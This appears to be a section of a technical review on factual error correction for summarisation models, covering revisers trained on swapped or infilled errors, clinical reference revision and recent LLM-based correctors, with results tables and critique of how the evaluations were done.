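In *Factual Error Correction for Abstractive Summarization Models*, Cao, Dong and colleagues (2020) trained BART to undo swaps of names, numbers, dates and pronouns in CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. The swaps were the same as FactCC's, except that an entity could only be replaced by another of the same type. They corrupted 30% of the references, to match an earlier estimate of how often real summaries contain errors, and left the rest unchanged so that BART would learn when not to edit.

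BART restored 62% of the held-out corrupted references exactly. It did much worse on real errors, which Cao and colleagues tested with the 503 labelled sentences from FactCC's test set:

| Before revision | Number | Faithful after revision | Unfaithful after revision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfaithful | 62 | 11 | 51 |
| Faithful | 441 | 436 | 5 |

The reviser corrected 11 unfaithful sentences but made five faithful ones unfaithful, so the number of unfaithful sentences fell only from 62 to 56. Most of its failures were sentences it left unchanged, since it edited only 19 of the original 62.

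One failure involved the terrorist-attack summary mentioned earlier, which put "147 people, including 142 students" in critical condition instead of 19. The reviser changed 147 to 19, which left "19 people, including 142 students". Every error in its training data could be fixed with a single replacement, so it had not been trained to delete a phrase as well.

Cao and Wang included this kind of reviser in their comparison with contrastive training. They applied it to summaries by BART and PEGASUS and scored the results with QuestEval and the FactCC detector:

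| Summaries | QuestEval, before | QuestEval, after | FactCC, before | FactCC, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BART, XSum | 33.09 | 33.12 | 23.92 | 24.14 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 50.94 | 50.93 | 49.07 | 49.06 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 32.50 | 32.55 | 25.48 | 25.15 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 50.21 | 49.48 | 44.44 | 32.96 |

Revision barely changed the FactCC and ROUGE-L scores in the first three rows, so the reviser probably left nearly all of those summaries alone. In the last row, it lowered both scores. FactCC was trained on swapped names and numbers, so the 11-point drop in its score suggests that the reviser was introducing such swaps.

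### Swapping the right name back in

A swap can also be the repair. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, worked on XSum, where many errors are names and numbers that the article does not contain. Suppose that a summariser has written "Sheffield council approved £4.2m for a tram study". Their method has three steps:

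1. Find the names and numbers in the summary that do not occur in the source, here Sheffield.
2. Replace each with every entity of the same type from the source. This gives one candidate with Leeds and one with Bradford.
3. Score the candidates and the original summary with a trained ranker, and keep the best.

The ranker is a version of BART that outputs a score between 0 and 1. It trained on XSum references whose names and numbers all occur in the article, paired with versions in which a program had swapped one for another from the same article. With *y*⁺ as the score of the reference and *y*⁻ as that of the false version, the loss is

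L = −log *y*⁺ − log(1 − *y*⁻) + max(0, *y*⁻ − *y*⁺ + γ).

The first two terms are the usual loss for a detector. The third penalises the ranker unless it scores the reference higher than the false summary by at least a margin γ. If γ is 0.2 and the ranker gives Leeds 0.7 and Bradford 0.6, the third term is 0.1. It falls to zero once the score for Leeds is at least 0.2 higher.

The method changed 13.3% of BART's summaries. Two experts compared 95 of the changed summaries with the originals:

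| Verdict | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

This is a much better result than Cao and colleagues had on real errors, but it covers only the summaries that changed. Across all of BART's summaries, the gain is about five more faithful summaries per hundred.

The method also turned many extrinsic errors into intrinsic ones, which are harder to notice because the wrong entity appears in the article. This happens when the article does not contain the right answer. For example, BART wrote that the former German chancellor Helmut Kohl had died aged 87, which was true but not in the article, and the method changed 87 to 39. The ranker could have kept the original, but its training had never included a case where every candidate was wrong.

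### Undoing infilled errors

Balachandran, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Diverse Factual Errors in Abstractive Summarization*, wanted a reviser that could also repair wrong actions and descriptions. They called it FactEdit and made its training errors by infilling:

1. Take the first five sentences of each article and mask a subject, an object or the relation between them. Train BART to restore the phrase from the rest of the article.
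2. Mask the same kinds of phrase in the references, one at a time, and have this model list possible fills in order of probability.
3. Skip the likeliest fills, which are probably right, and use those ranked from 5th to 15th as errors.

For "Leeds council ____ £4.2m for a tram study", "approved" might rank high and "refused" lower. Because the model's input includes the article, even its unlikely fills tend to fit the topic. In a manual check of 500 examples, more than 90% of the fills were wrong. A second BART then learned to restore the references from about 1.2 million false versions for CNN/DailyMail and 0.7 million for XSum. A fifth of its training examples needed no correction.

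The paper's main results come from FRANK, a collection of human-labelled summaries by nine systems. On XSum summaries from four of them, FactEdit raised the share that Goyal and Durrett's detector accepted from an average of 3% to 34%. On CNN/DailyMail summaries from the other five, which include BART, the paper reports an average gain of about 11 points, but that figure matches its table only without the system whose summaries FactEdit made worse. With all five systems, the gain is about 8 points.

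FactEdit raised the share of BART's summaries that the detector accepted, but the size of the gain depended on the test. On the FRANK summaries from CNN/DailyMail, the share rose from 72.6% to 78.9%. On the full test sets, it rose only from 74.9% to 75.7% for CNN/DailyMail and from 20.0% to 20.1% for XSum. These gains may have been smaller because the reviser in that test was a BART model of the same size as the summariser, so it may have assigned high probability to the same wrong names.

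Balachandran and colleagues also trained a reviser on the kind of swaps Cao and colleagues used. On the full CNN/DailyMail test set, it lowered the share of BART's summaries that FactCC accepted from 75.8% to 50.0%. FactEdit left the share almost unchanged at 75.5%, so its clearest advantage in this test was that it did less damage. The swap-trained reviser's result agrees with the harm that Cao and Wang saw on PEGASUS summaries, though they saw none on BART's.

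FactEdit still rewrites some correct summaries, so Balachandran and colleagues recommend running a detector first and revising only the summaries it rejects. This raised the FactCC figure to 76.0%, but FactCC also chose which summaries to revise. The extra step raised the score from Goyal and Durrett's detector from 78.9% to 81.7% on the FRANK summaries by BART, but lowered it from 75.7% to 75.4% on the full CNN/DailyMail test set. The average CNN/DailyMail gains above already include this step. The only human comparison covered 20 summaries. Two annotators rated FactEdit's revisions 3.3 out of 5 for factuality and the swap-trained reviser's 3.1, but did not rate the original summaries.

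### Revising the references

Repairing a summariser's training data leaves fewer false claims for it to learn. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* describes a reviser for MIMIC-III, where 417,318 reference sentences passed the team's automatic test of support and 595,300 failed. The team corrupted the supported sentences with ReDRESS, its method that combines swapping and infilling, then trained BART to restore them and used the trained model to rewrite the unsupported sentences.

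Because the notes are too long for BART, a program first finds up to five source sentences that bear on the reference sentence. It compares the embedding of each reference token with those in a source sentence and records the closest match, *a*ₖ. It then picks the source sentence with the highest weighted average,

score = Σₖ *w*ₖ*a*ₖ / Σₖ *w*ₖ,

where *k* runs over the reference tokens and every weight *w*ₖ starts at 1. After each pick, the weight of a token falls to 1 minus its best match so far. A token with a match of 0.9 drops to 0.1, so the next pick favours the parts of the sentence that still lack evidence. The program discards picks that add little. If a medical term occurs in the notes but in none of the picks, it adds the sentence that uses the term most similarly.

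The reviser trains on two kinds of positive and two kinds of negative. In this tram version, the evidence is either the source sentence about Leeds or the one about Bradford:

| Kind | Sentence to revise | Evidence | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Network Rail requested £6m for a tram study. | Leeds | Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
| Positive | Bradford rejected a tram plan. | Leeds | Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |
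| Negative | Network Rail requested £6m for a tram study. | Leeds | Sheffield council approved £6m for a tram study. |
| Negative | Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study. | Bradford | Leeds council approved £4.2m for a tram study. |

The first row is the basic reversal, and its input is the least supported of ReDRESS's five versions. The second pairs the evidence with another sentence from the same reference, so the reviser has to ignore its input and summarise the evidence. The third uses another ReDRESS error as the output to avoid. The fourth teaches the reviser to change a sentence when the evidence is about something else.

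Training makes the positive outputs more likely and applies an unlikelihood penalty to the negative ones:

L = −E₊[log p(*r*ₒᵤₜ | *r*ᵢₙ, *S*)] − E₋[log(1 − p(*r*ₒᵤₜ | *r*ᵢₙ, *S*))].

Here *r*ᵢₙ is the sentence to revise, *r*ₒᵤₜ is the output, *S* is the evidence, and E₊ and E₋ are averages over the positives and negatives. The paper and Adams's thesis both omit the minus sign from the first term. This must be a mistake, because minimising that version would make correct revisions less likely.

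### Controlling how much to change

Some reference sentences need two words deleted and others need replacing entirely. Early versions of the reviser changed the first kind too much and the second kind too little. The team therefore added two codes to the input. The first gives the share of the output's words that also occur in the sentence to revise, and the second gives the share that occur in the evidence. In the first row of the table, four of the eight output words come from the Network Rail sentence, so the first code is 50%. Six of the eight occur in "Leeds council voted on Tuesday to spend £4.2m on a tram study", so the second is 75%. The program groups both shares into bands of ten percentage points.

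When the reviser works on a real unsupported sentence, there is no correct output from which to calculate the codes. The team therefore estimated the first code from the share of the sentence's words that appear in the evidence. They varied the second code to get ten candidates, from free rewording to near copying, and tried two ways of choosing among them. The "less abstractive" version keeps the candidate with the highest BERTScore precision against the evidence. The "more abstractive" version also penalises long copied passages.

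### Summarisers trained on revised references

The team trained Longformer, a summariser that can read long inputs, on several versions of the references. The filtered version kept only the better-supported references. The copying version replaced each unsupported sentence with the nearest source sentence, without using a reviser.

| References | Training examples | Hallucinated entities | Sentences entailed | Supported entities covered |
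| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45,000 | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Filtered | 6,000 | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Copied | 45,000 | 5.4% | 78.6% | 52.4% |
| Revised, less abstractive | 45,000 | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Revised, more abstractive | 45,000 | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

The last column is the share of a reference's supported medical terms that the new summary includes. Revision improved both faithfulness and coverage, while filtering slightly reduced coverage, probably because it left so few examples.

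Copying achieved most of the gain in faithfulness without any manufactured errors. The less abstractive reviser did better than copying by 1.6 points on hallucinated entities and 5.1 on entailment, while the more abstractive one did slightly worse than copying on both. The reviser mainly adds coverage and readable prose. In the paper's example, the summariser trained on copied sentences reproduces note headings and lists of measurements.

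The team also removed parts of the more abstractive reviser one at a time and trained a new summariser each time:

| Reviser | Sentences entailed |
| --- | --- |
| Complete | 76.3% |
| Without mismatched sentences | 73.8% |
| Without negatives | 72.4% |
| Without ReDRESS errors | 72.1% |
| Without codes | 62.5% |

ReDRESS's errors contributed about four points. Removing the codes led to a larger drop, of nearly 14 points, but it also removed the ten candidates and the choice between them, so much of that drop may come from losing the ability to pick the best of ten attempts.

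An experienced clinician rated summaries for ten patients from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had written which:

| Quality rated | Original references | Filtered references | Revised references (more abstractive) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency with the notes | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Relevance | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Fluency | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Revision clearly beat the original references on consistency. Its lead over filtering was 0.3 points, which is small given ten patients and one rater, although the gap was wide on the automatic measures. The clinician did not rate the less abstractive version, which has the best automatic scores.

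Coherence fell, perhaps because the reviser rewrites each sentence without knowing its place in the summary. Doctors usually describe the problem, then the tests, diagnosis and treatment. One low-rated summary ended by reporting that the patient had another chest scan, without giving the result. The ratings varied widely, though, and the revised version was rated the most coherent for three of the ten patients.

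### How independent are the automatic measures?

The team used medical term matching and BERTScore to test whether reference sentences were supported. The hallucination rate in the results uses the same rule for matching terms. The team also used BERTScore to choose between the ten candidates and, along with other measures, to evaluate the finished summaries. A reviser could therefore learn to score well on both tests without becoming more faithful.

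The paper's first example shows how that can happen. A reference sentence about a woman with lung disease mentions cough medicines that are not in the matching notes. The reviser removed them and wrote that on arrival "she was on BiPAP and had a cough". The notes mention both the cough and BiPAP, a form of breathing support, so the sentence passes the test for terms. But according to the notes, staff had taken her off BiPAP before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen. The paper presents the revision as supported, but the notes seem to contradict it.

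The entailment score is more independent, since it comes from a model trained on clinicians' judgements and was not used to define support. It may still reward copying. Adams acknowledges in the thesis that this work relied heavily on automatic measures because human labels were scarce. The thesis also describes later annotation in which experts found wrong claims and serious omissions in summaries that copied most of their text, and existing measures missed these errors.

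The team also tried the reviser on finished summaries. Among sentences that copied the same amount from the notes, the revised ones were more often entailed, especially when the team generated several candidates and kept the best. However, the same entailment model picked the best candidate and scored the results. The clinician's ratings are the strongest evidence for revising references because they don't depend on any of these rules.

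### Correctors from 2025 and 2026

Newer correctors train on errors that language models insert on request. *HAD* describes versions of the open models Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 that name the type of error, mark it and rewrite the text in one pass. The highest F1 for correction, 81.9, came from a 14-billion-parameter version that has to decide whether there is an error but not which type. The full version scored 78.0, the older FAVA editor 66.3 and GPT-4o 62.9. The score counts words shared with the original text, so it favours a model trained to restore that wording over one that makes an equally good correction in other words. It also covers only texts with errors, so it does not measure how often the models damage correct ones.

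GPT-4o wrote the errors in both that test and the training data, though people checked the test set. On FaithBench, which contains real summaries by language models, the full 14-billion-parameter version separated faithful from unfaithful summaries with a balanced accuracy of only 51.9%. The test is hard for other models too (GPT-4o reached 56.3%), but a corrector that cannot tell which summaries are wrong is unlikely to repair them reliably. The paper gives no correction scores for real summaries. According to the paper, the method handles only one wrong span per text.

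Tan, Huang and Wu (2025), in *FRED*, trained correctors for answers to questions about financial reports. A language model inserted tagged errors such as wrong dates, numbers and companies. After filtering, the larger training set had 36,000 examples, about a third of them correct. Three models then judged how well the source supported the answers before and after correction:

| Corrector | Judge: GPT-4 Turbo | Judge: o3-mini | Judge: Llama Scout |
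| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.1 | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Phi-4-mini, trained (4 billion parameters) | 78.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| Phi-4, trained (14 billion parameters) | 91.4 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| o3, prompted | 91.0 | 94.5 | 90.4 |

Training on inserted errors brought a small open model close to o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time. Which of the two scores higher depends on the judge. o3-mini rated o3 higher and may be biased towards it as a larger model in the same family, but Llama Scout also rated o3 higher. As with *HAD*, the same procedure produced the training and test errors, so the table does not show whether Tan and colleagues' models can correct mistakes that a financial assistant makes on its own.

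o3 had no special training for this task, which raises the question of whether a reviser needs manufactured errors at all. *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) compares trained editors with language models that receive a list of error types and explain their reasoning before rewriting. Llama edited significantly better than CompEdit, a smaller trained editor, but took much longer to run.

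Prompted revisers still seem to need help finding the errors. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) reports that when Llama 3.1 revised its own summaries unaided, it removed some superficial errors but left much of the unsupported content. Revisions guided by a detector consistently reduced several kinds of error, particularly invented conditions and procedures. In the same study, ordinary training on references written by clinicians nearly doubled the number of hallucinations.
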